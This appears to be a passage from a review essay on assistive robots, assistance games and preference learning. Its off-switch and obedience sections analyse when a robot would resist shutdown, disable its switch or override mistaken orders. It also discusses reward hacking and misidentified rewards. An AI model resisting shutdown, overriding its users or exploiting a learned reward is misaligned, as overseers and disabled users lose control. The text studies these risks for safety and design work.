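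Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, put 18 people in a similar situation with a real arm. They had to pick up an object behind two others, but the robot's list contained only the two in front. The robot's share of control never exceeded 80%, so people could force the arm past those two, but they did significantly worse than with no assistance. Their frustration averaged 5.28 on a seven-point scale, against 1.61 when they steered unaided. One participant said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Nobody chose this version as their favourite.

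Belsare and colleagues' own system makes its list from the view of a camera on the robot's wrist. Software counts the objects in view, divides the three-dimensional image into that many clusters and treats the centre of each as a possible goal. Frustration fell to 2.11 with this system, and most participants preferred it to the alternatives. But a list of visible objects leaves out any goal other than grasping one, such as pushing a cup aside. Three of the 18 participants preferred to steer unaided in every task, including one in which the robot's list was complete.

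Zurek and colleagues instead have the robot check whether any goal on its list explains the person's movements. Most methods fix β in advance, but theirs estimates it separately for each goal. In its simplest form, the estimate is

β = (number of time steps × number of directions of control) / (2 × excess cost)

The excess is how much worse the person's path is than the best path to that goal, like the extra centimetres in Dragan and Srinivasa's method. After ten steps with three directions of control, an excess of 1 cm gives β = 15 and an excess of 20 cm gives β = 0.75. The robot's share of control is 1 − 1/β, or zero if β is below 1, so the robot would take 93% in the first case and none in the second.

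Eleven people tried this with a keyboard and a simulated arm. When the robot knew the goal, the method took significantly less effort than steering unaided. When the robot did not know the goal, people did about as well as they did unaided and significantly better than with ordinary blending, because the robot did not interfere. The participants then gave five demonstrations of each new task, from which the robot learned a new reward by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The reward was a neural network instead of a weighted sum, so the designer did not have to list the features in advance. Afterwards, people could pour from a cup with less effort than unaided.

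A robot's list of features can be incomplete too. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a person wants the robot to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's features don't include height above the table. No combination of weights explains what the person does, so β is low for all of them, and the robot can infer that something is missing. This check is less reliable when the robot has many features, because some combination may fit the person's first few actions fairly well. As Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, the robot may then mistake a missing feature for slight human error.

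### Telling mistakes from desires

The opposite mistake is a greater danger for people with tremor. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very erratic user aiming for a listed goal may appear to be doing something new. The robot would then hand back control to someone who needs help because their movements are erratic. Zurek's and Belsare's teams recruited participants on university campuses, so we can't tell from their results how often this would happen to disabled users.

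Random slips tend to cancel out over many commands, but a steady bias does not. Suppose a person's weak wrist pulls the joystick to the left. When they want the left-hand cup, 90% of their pushes go left, and when they want the right-hand cup, 60% still do. Now suppose the robot records six pushes to the left and four to the right. The standard model with β = 1 gives the left-hand cup a probability of 88%. A model that includes the pull gives the right-hand cup a probability of 96%, because four rightward pushes would be very unusual from someone who wanted the left-hand one. More data in the same proportions would make the standard model more certain of the wrong cup.

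The robot cannot separate what the person wants from the errors they make by observing their pushes alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's errors. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The ten pushes might come from someone who wants the right cup and has a weak wrist, or from someone who wants the left cup and steers carelessly. Watching the person in new environments would have solved the tea problem, but it is not guaranteed to help here.

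Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. One of the simplest is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, including every jerk of the joystick. Another is that they want nothing and would act the same way whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that for any sensible account of someone's goals and errors, there is a similarly simple one in which the person wants the opposite and always gets it wrong.

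These results apply to a robot that knows nothing about how people make mistakes, but designers usually know something. A therapist, for example, knows that someone with a weak wrist is not veering left on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such knowledge can solve the problem, but they call it a normative assumption because it cannot come from observation alone. One practical way for a robot to get this knowledge is to ask the person to reach for a series of named cups and measure how their pushes differ from a straight line. The robot must assume that the person is trying to reach the cup it named, but that assumption is fairly safe in this setting.

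Input devices can also make a person's commands misleading. The joystick in Belsare and colleagues' experiment moved the arm either horizontally or vertically, and people switched between the two. Someone using such a device to reach for a high shelf may have to move sideways first, which looks like a reach for something on the table. Dragan and Srinivasa saw people move one joint at a time to make the task easier, even with whole-body control. The robot should therefore compare each command with the others the device allowed at that moment, rather than with the diagonal movement a person with full control would have made. Slow devices also force the robot to either act on less evidence or make the person wait for help. Someone who steers by sipping and puffing on a tube may give one command in the time a joystick user gives dozens.

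### Using common sense about the scene

Newer systems use vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, to interpret a person's movements in context. In Liu, Shah and colleagues' *Casper* (2025), one such model lists plausible actions the person could take with the objects in view. A second model picks the most likely action based on how the person has been steering the robot. The system runs the second model several times and makes a spoken suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. The person then presses a key to accept or refuse it.

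Thirteen non-disabled people used Casper to control a real mobile robot in three tasks with several steps each. They succeeded in 88.9% of attempts and took 218.5 seconds on average, compared with 76.4% and 256 seconds when they steered unaided. Two older ways of inferring the goal did much worse than unaided steering, even though Casper predicted the type of action for them and they only had to choose the object. The success rate was 40.3% when the robot assumed that people wanted the nearest object and 45.0% when it used Bayes' rule. In a separate test on recorded movements, an older method picked a box of sweetener as the place to pour pasta because the gripper had moved closer to it than to the pan.

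If the robot asks first, the person can refuse a wrong guess with one key press instead of struggling against the arm. The person still has to steer without help while Casper gathers information for its guess, and Casper became more accurate as it saw more steering, up to about 100 time steps. Liu and colleagues say the next step is to test the system with people who have motor or cognitive disabilities.

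Common sense also suggests what most people want, which may not be what this person wants. Liu and colleagues describe someone moving a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot, where common sense favours the pot. A person who wants to put the jar beside the laptop would have to refuse the suggestion. Casper also describes every intention as an action and an object, so it cannot represent a preference for a particular path or style of movement. The path or style of movement may be what bothered some of the people in Javdani and colleagues' study.

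People who can speak easily can tell the robot their goal. In Song, Fu and colleagues' *Assistron* (2026), the user gives a spoken instruction, and a model that turns images and language into movements carries out the reach. Such models tend to fail when the arm is about to touch something, so the system prompts the user to intervene at that point. Song and colleagues report significantly more successes than with the robot working alone and significantly less effort than with manual control. But as Belsare and colleagues point out, many disabled users cannot rely on speech, and for them the robot still has to infer the goal from movements that may be slow, few and inaccurate.

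## Does it help if the robot knows that it is unsure of the goal?

Most of the robots in those experiments estimated a probability for each goal and then followed a separate rule, chosen by a designer, for how much to help, such as taking 95% of the control at 95% confidence. In an *assistance game*, the robot's uncertainty about the goal is part of the problem it has to solve, so the solution also determines when it should help, ask or wait.

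### A shared reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot who share one reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The reward depends on the state s, the person's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ, and θ, which represents what the person wants. In the room with four doors, θ would determine whether the garden or the kitchen earns 10. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a *belief*, a probability for each possible value of θ, which it updates as it watches the person act.

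The robot always tries to maximise the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn to bring them coffee. If it instead adopted the reward it learned by IRL as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

Ordinary IRL also assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this is often not the best way for them to act. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot would conclude that they prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot makes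 50 of each, worth 50. The person benefits from teaching the robot, even without a bonus for doing so, because both get the same reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about the goal. This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, one in which part of the state is hidden. Such problems are usually very hard to solve exactly, and for years researchers could only solve small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor and removes the assumption that the person always acts optimally.

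### When the robot should ask, act or wait

Suppose the robot in the room with four doors assigns a 70% probability to the kitchen being the person's goal and 30% to the garden. Arrival earns 10, γ is 0.9 and the horizon is three steps. If the robot spends one step asking where the person wants to go, it then opens the right door and the person arrives at step 2, for a reward of 8.1. If it opens the kitchen door straight away and the guess is right, the person arrives at step 1, for a reward of 9. If the guess is wrong, the robot can still open a garden door next, for a reward of 8.1. The robot should therefore guess, because guessing has an expected reward of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8.1 = 8.73.

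If the robot's battery will last for only one door, guessing is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, which is less than asking is worth, so the robot should ask. In general, guessing is worth 9 times the probability of the likelier goal, so the robot should ask whenever that probability is below 90%. This threshold follows from the discount factor and the fact that a wrong guess is final, and no designer picked it.

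A question is useful only if the answer could change what the robot does. Asking whether the person prefers door C or door D could remove one bit of uncertainty, but if both lead to the same garden and the person doesn't mind which they use, the answer doesn't help the robot. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to assistants based on language models. The software generates several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. In a test of household planning with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer,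 it often calculated that asking first had no benefit, as with the robot that can open a second door.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) introduces *delayed specification* games, which are assistance games in which the robot learns the true reward only after a certain time and can't ask or find out anything about it before then. The best policy balances the reward the robot expects against its ability to serve whichever reward turns out to be the true one. Suppose a robot could fold away the garden ramp while its user is asleep. The extra floor space is worth 1, a trip to the garden is worth 10, and there won't be time to put the ramp back. If there is a 30% chance that the user will want the garden, the expected loss from folding the ramp is 3, so the robot leaves it out. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is only 0.5, so the robot folds it. An assistance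 game therefore protects options only as far as the robot believes the person may want them, and it doesn't protect a goal that is missing from the robot's list of possible goals.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

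Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes a mistake, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working, even though its reward has no term for the switch.

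Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds however confident the robot is, provided the person makes no mistakes and the robot gives some probability to both outcomes. The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about what the action is worth. A power cut that stopped the robot at random would carry no such information, so the robot would have reason to prevent it.

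Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This equals 2 when e is 0.4. Above that error rate, the robot does better by acting without permission.

The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. If the robot assigns probability p to the action being good, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). The robot therefore defers only if the person's chance of being wrong, e, is less than the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, 1 − p.

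### People with noisy input

The rule is hard on people whose disability makes their commands unreliable, because they lose their veto at a lower level of robot confidence. A person with an error rate of 2% keeps their veto until the robot is 98% confident. Someone whose tremor makes them press the wrong button 10% of the time loses it at 90%, and someone who errs 30% of the time loses it at 70%.

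Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not intend this. Their example of a person who should not have an off switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, and they say the same argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Unlike the toddler, the adult understands what the car is doing but has trouble pressing the button. But e includes every wrong press, whatever the cause. A robot that learns e by counting mistakes will treat the toddler and the adult alike unless its designer gives it a model that separates poor judgement from poor motor control.

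Their model of error is a version of the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are high. It therefore understates the problem for someone whose tremor doesn't ease at those moments.

A better switch can lower the error rate. If each press is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three presses is wrong 21.6% of the time, so the person keeps their veto until the robot is 78% confident instead of 70%. Pressing three times takes more effort and slows the response, which could matter in an emergency. Repetition also does little to correct a steady pull in one direction. A large button by the head may work better than three presses of a small one. The designer should measure errors on that button separately instead of assuming that someone who has trouble steering the robot will also have trouble stopping it.

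Designers could also make the robot less sure of itself, but it may then defer when acting would be better. Suppose the robot is right to be 95% confident and the person errs 10% of the time. Acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so a robot that defers because of this added doubt loses half a point on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, because a robot that is too unsure also proposes the wrong ones.

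### A larger game

Researchers had previously solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A software assistant helped a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, but only the person could see the plan of the house. Each correct change to a block earned 1 point and each incorrect change lost 1, whether the person or the assistant made it.

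They first tried a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO, which adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The assistant built almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to avoid placing them. After much tuning, it built about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests promising actions and estimates the remaining reward. The program uses these predictions to simulate many possible continuations before choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break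 from 200 to 158.

An assistant trained with simulated people may be useless to real ones if the simulation is poor. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that chose actions only to maximise reward predicted people badly and built much faster than the people did. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. Using one of these models, the researchers compared AssistanceZero with two methods based on how companies train language models. One assistant predicted what a person would do next and did it when confident, and the other also learned to imitate an expert human helper. Each built less than 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%.

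Sixteen real people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants: AssistanceZero, the assistant that imitated an expert, and a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

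This is good evidence that software can solve large assistance games and that the results carry over to real people, at least in a video game. It is weaker evidence about autonomy. A correct block earned the same reward whether the person or the assistant placed it, so the assistant had no reason to leave any blocks for a person who enjoyed building. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the PPO assistant only for its own blocks, but warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the person from building.

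### Settling the goal with one action

In a small game, a robot can sometimes work out a person's goal from a single action if it treats the action as a deliberate hint. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) applied this idea to assistance games. The *pedagogic* person chooses actions partly for what they will teach the robot, and the *pragmatic* robot interprets those actions with this in mind.

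In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) give an example in which a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the person wants the wide shape. The person puts a block at the side.

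A robot using ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, while someone who wants the tall shape would do it half the time. If b is its starting belief in the wide shape, its new belief is at most

2b / (1 + b)

For b = 0.2 this is 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and ruins the wide shape. If the person had put their own block on top, the shape would already have been wrong. Whenever b is below one third, the person cannot get the wide shape.

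A pragmatic robot also considers where the person could have put their block but didn't. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have put it on top, because this rules out the wide shape. The person put it at the side, so they must want the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot's belief that they want the wide shape rises to 100%, whatever it was before. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and sending the signal doesn't lower the person's reward.

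They call a robot *corrigible* if, from any starting belief, the person can steer it to any goal on its list with one action. AI safety researchers usually use the word more broadly, for systems that accept correction, including being switched off. A robot could meet the narrower definition and still ignore a stop button.

The result also depends on the person being very consistent. With b = 0.2 and the robot's β set to 1, Lazarski and Fisac's formulas give the wide shape a probability of 71% if the person's β is 5, but only 31% if it is 1. If the person's hand slips, a robot that assumes a high β will treat the slip as a deliberate signal and become almost certain of the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic robots respond more to people even when the model of the person is wrong. This responsiveness helps when the person's action is intentional. They tested the method only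 in calculations for the block example, without real people.

### Agreeing on what signals mean

Someone who controls a robot with two switches may want it to do ten things, so the person and the robot have to settle what each switch means. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of this kind over many rounds. In each round the person has a wish, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the wish, and responds. Both then see the reward.

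Trying every combination of policies would take far too long because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Ten wishes, two switches and ten responses already give 2¹⁰ × 10² = 102,400. But adding another signal and response to a list helps less when the list is already long, and mathematicians have efficient methods for problems with such diminishing returns. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use them to guarantee that, in the long run, the pair earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned (e here is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not an error rate). They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

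The shortfall from the 63% shrinks slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. The proof also requires the person to follow their own algorithm, which recalculates the best joint policy as their wishes come in, and few people would operate a wheelchair that way. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas the robot in the original assistance game never does. A user could supply the reward by rating each response, but that would take more effort. The 63% is best understood as the most that any efficient method can guarantee, and no experiment has shown that people reach it.

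### When the robot becomes sure

In an assistance game, the robot defers because it can learn about the person's goal from their decisions. As it becomes more certain of the goal, it has less to learn and so less reason to defer. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot with a correct model eventually follows only the orders that are best for them. This achieves a higher reward than obeying every order, so a robot with a perfect model would be right to disobey mistaken ones.

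Even then, the person has lost the chance to decide for themselves. If someone asks for a second helping and the robot correctly predicts that they will regret it, the robot can raise their reward by refusing. An assistance game can account for this loss by including the value of deciding in θ. In the earlier example, where the robot was 95% confident and the person had a 10% error rate, acting was worth 9 and deferring 8.5. If making the decision is worth 1 to the person, deferring rises to 9.5 and the robot should wait for them. But the designer has to include this value in the robot's model of what people may care about, because the robot cannot learn a value that the model leaves out.

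More often, the robot will be confident in a false belief about what the person wants. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than one that obeyed every order. People may also still be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were learning which options were good, and found that an assistant that ignored this could leave them worse off than having no assistant. A robot could make the same mistake by treating someone's first few choices of new foods as settled preferences.

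*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot can be uncertain about θ and still ignore an order to stop. In its example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a programming error that changes the minus sign to a plus, and it is certain that this formula is right. It expects the risky action to earn either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. When θ is 1, the action actually earns −50. This happens in 5% of games and lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the person can gain from the other games.

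Milli and colleagues suggest two precautions. Designers should include too many features rather than too few, because irrelevant features made the simulated robot more obedient and it still learned to help. The robot should also obey every order during a trial period and check whether the orders fit its model. If the model often implies that the robot should have refused an order even with no earlier evidence against it, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulation, a trial of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The trial would not detect a need that first arises after it ends.

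Keeping some uncertainty helps too, but it isn't enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their off-switch game gives the robot no other way to learn what the person wants. A home robot with cameras has many other ways to learn this, and might do better by disabling the switch, watching the person for a while and then deciding for itself.

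Carey proposes building in a command that the robot must obey, instead of relying on its reasoning. In his example, a robot hard-coded to shut down when told earns the person 0.9 points on average, because the person can stop it if it is faulty. This needs only one small part of the system to work correctly. But a faulty robot will avoid situations where the person can give the command, if it can. On a wheelchair, a switch that cuts power to the motors would stop the robot whatever it believed, as long as the robot could not move the switch out of the person's reach.

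## Can ratings and corrections teach a robot to leave people in control?

People who cannot easily show a robot what they want can often say which of two attempts they liked better, or push its arm when it goes wrong. Either kind of feedback can teach a robot to wait for permission, if its model can distinguish waiting from whatever else tends to happen at the same time. A harder problem is that people sometimes approve of help that takes decisions away from them.

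### From comparisons to a reward

In preference-based reward learning, the person sees two behaviours, A and B, and picks the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that they pick B:

P(B) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the reward for a whole behaviour, added up over its steps. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β = 1. It also works in reverse, so the robot can calculate the gap between two rewards from how often the person prefers one behaviour:

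r(B) − r(A) = ln(P(B) / (1 − P(B)))

Suppose a feeding robot can either hold the fork near the person's mouth until they nod, or bring it in as soon as it is loaded. If the person prefers waiting in 80% of comparisons, the reward gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

When there are many behaviours to compare, a computer looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, as in IRL. This function is often a neural network that takes in measurements of the scene and returns a number. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the fitted reward as if it were the true one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train software to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Non-experts compared short clips covering less than 1% of what the software did, and about an hour of their time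 was enough to teach it complex new behaviours.

### Crediting the wrong feature

Suppose the feeding robot's measurements don't record the nod but do record how long each bite takes, which is 12 seconds when the robot waits and 5 when it doesn't. The model can then fit the person's choices only as a preference for slow bites, worth about 0.2 per extra second (1.39 / 7). This explanation fits the choices exactly as well as the right one.

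Training on this reward produces a robot that moves as slowly as it can and still puts the fork in the person's mouth without permission. A 20-second bite without a nod earns 1.6 more reward than the 12-second bite with a nod, and the model predicts that the person would prefer the slower bite 83% of the time.

More comparisons of the same two behaviours would only make the model more certain that slowness explains the choices. Comparing a slow bite without a nod with a quick bite after one would expose the mistake, but the designer would have to think to include that comparison. Even then, a model with no record of the nod could learn only that slowness is the wrong explanation.

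### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was an early systematic study of this problem. The researchers simulated the robots, the people and the preferences. Each task had a "true" reward, which they used to pick the better of two behaviours and later to judge the robot. The behaviours came from a well-trained robot whose actions they made random to varying degrees.

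The model was given 52,326 comparisons and all the measurements it needed to work out the true reward. It was then tested on new comparisons, and a robot was trained on the reward it had learned.

| Simulated task | New preferences predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
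| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Moving that way brings the spoon closer only until it reaches the mouth, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon went past, so the robot moved it towards the back of the person's head. Reinforcement learning had optimised the learned reward well. On that reward, this robot scored 277 on average, against 124 for the robot trained on the true reward. On the true reward, it scored −27, against 129 for the other robot.

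Some of the model's measurements were *distractor features*, which have no bearing on the true reward. In the reaching task, they included the speed of the arm's joints. Joint speed was slightly higher in the better recorded attempts, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. Removing the distractors greatly improved its behaviour but did not help the feeding robot, because that robot's model was misled by the spoon's position relative to the mouth, a measurement the task requires.

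The robots also behaved much worse when the researchers made the simulated person choose less consistently. The models still predicted preferences accurately, so a designer who checked only their accuracy would have missed the problem. This is a particular concern for people whose disability makes them press the wrong button.

Tien and colleagues ran a separate test that is the closest parallel to the missing nod, in which they hid the food from the feeding robot. When the food was visible to the reward model, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When it was hidden, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4.0% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the model needed that measurement to learn the reward even though the robot could do the task without it.

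The itch-scratching robot kept failing even when the researchers gave the model more data, more capacity and error-free preferences. It improved greatly once they added a measurement of whether the robot had scratched. Tien and colleagues suspect that such models perform poorly when a measurement matters only in certain contexts. Permission is one such case, since the same movement of the fork is welcome only after a nod. A designer who wants the robot to wait should probably give the model a direct record of whether the person has agreed, rather than rely on it to infer agreement from the position of the head.

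### Asking people for their reasons

Later work tries to get more information out of each comparison. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) pairs each preference with a short reason. The robot's behaviour is represented as a vector, and a language model turns the reason into a direction in the same space. The method splits each behaviour vector into a part along this direction and a remainder, and trains the reward so that the first part accounts for the preference.

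The researchers tested whether giving reasons for preferences helps a model predict them, using a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training examples for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. When they swapped the colours, an ordinary model predicted the right preference 54% of the time, little better than chance. A model trained on two tasks with the reason "the cube is larger" was right 82% of the time, and 78% when only a quarter of the preferences came with a reason. With four tasks, however, the same version was slightly worse than a model that ignored the reasons at judging how the arm pulled a cube.

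If a user of the feeding robot explained a preference with "because it waited for my nod," that one reason would show that they liked the waiting rather than the slowness. Someone who speaks with difficulty could give reasons only occasionally, and the result with a quarter of the reasons suggests that this might be enough. But software generated all the preferences and reasons in these tests. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect in practice. A robot that cannot detect a nod would also gain little from a reason that mentions one.

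### Learning from a push

A person who sees the robot doing something wrong may not want to wait for the next questionnaire. Many robot arms yield when someone pushes them and then return to their original path, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence about the reward. Their robot spreads the push smoothly over the rest of its planned path to estimate the path the person wanted. It then adjusts the weight of each feature:

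new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path)

where α sets how much the robot learns from one push. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the task.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried this on a real seven-joint arm that was carrying a cup. They had to keep the cup upright, close to the table or away from a laptop. They pushed with significantly less force and for less time than with an arm that yielded and then went back, and the arm did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other arm.

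Participants did not find the learning arm any more predictable, however. One person said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode". To stay in control, people need some idea of what the robot will learn from each push. The study tested whether people could pass on a preference that the researchers had given them, to a robot that had already been given the features that mattered. Bajcsy and colleagues expect that with more features, a robot will have to work out which one the person is trying to correct.

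The feeding robot can learn the wrong thing from a correction. Suppose it stops the fork 5 cm from the person's lips, and the person, who is still chewing, pushes it back to 25 cm. If distance from the face is the only relevant feature, with a starting weight of 0 and α = 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 × (25 − 5) = 2. The robot now favors greater distance, so it will hold the next bite further away, where it is harder to reach, and will still bring it before the person is ready.

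In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) accept that people's corrections are often imprecise, and they changed the method so the robot learns less by accident. This helps when a push is clumsy, but not when someone who is still chewing pushes the fork exactly as they meant to.

The reward in the 2017 study also subtracts a penalty for the effort the person puts in. This suits someone who wants the arm to do the job with little guidance, but it penalizes the involvement of someone who enjoys guiding it. Many people who need a robot arm do not have the strength to push one.

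### How much feedback disabled users can give

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) measured the effort of giving feedback with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen and gave their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire took them 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and describing their reactions in their own words, by speaking or typing, took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The third method, comparing every pair of settings, would have required 153 comparisons. Participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them after half an hour to prevent extreme fatigue.

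At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours, and the 52,326 in the simulations by Tien and colleagues would have taken one person about 640 hours. Methods that choose the most informative pairs need far fewer comparisons. Shankar and colleagues argue that even these methods would be too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they did not test any of them.

One system uses a language model to turn remarks such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" into rules for a robot, drawing on a framework that occupational therapists use to describe a person's needs. Participants largely agreed with the rules it wrote for them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe, but nobody has yet run them on the robot. The rules cover the robot's speed, its distance from the person and how often it announces what it is doing. The system had no setting for making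 the robot ask before coming closer, even if a participant requested it.

Some feeding robots personalise how each bite starts. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), the robot learns from feedback whether to continue when the person presses a button, when they open their mouth, or automatically. It also learns where to hold the plate and whether to speak. In an online study, sixty people judged the robot's choices for a series of five meals. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred these choices to those of a version that did not learn. This shows that a robot can use ordinary feedback to learn who should start each bite, once the designer has made that one of the options. It is weaker evidence of which signal people would want while being fed, because nobody in the study was eating.

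*WAFFLE* (2025) lets the person make part of that decision. Wearable sensors help the robot estimate whether the person is ready for a bite, and the person sets a threshold for how assertive the robot is. If the estimate is 70%, for example, the robot moves in when the threshold is 60% and waits when it is 90%. Fifteen people without motor impairments tested the system, and it also performed well for two people with motor impairments on a different robot arm. Setting a threshold takes one decision instead of dozens of comparisons, and the person can see what they have chosen.

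Some people would rather describe what they want than set amounts, though. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a study of how firmly a robot arm may press against the body, 10 of 11 people without mobility limitations had this preference. FEAST, the feeding system that *WAFFLE* used in its second test, takes instructions in words. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), FEAST's developers studied the needs of 21 disabled people, then tested the system for five days in homes with two community researchers. A language model turned the researchers' spoken or typed requests into changes to the robot's program.

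A person's preference in one setting may not hold in another. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) points out that researchers do not yet know how one person's preferences for a wearable robot's assistance relate across different conditions, or when combining them does harm. The man who enjoyed his feeding robot more at dinner than at breakfast would have had to teach it separately for each meal.

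### Do people approve of what keeps them in control?

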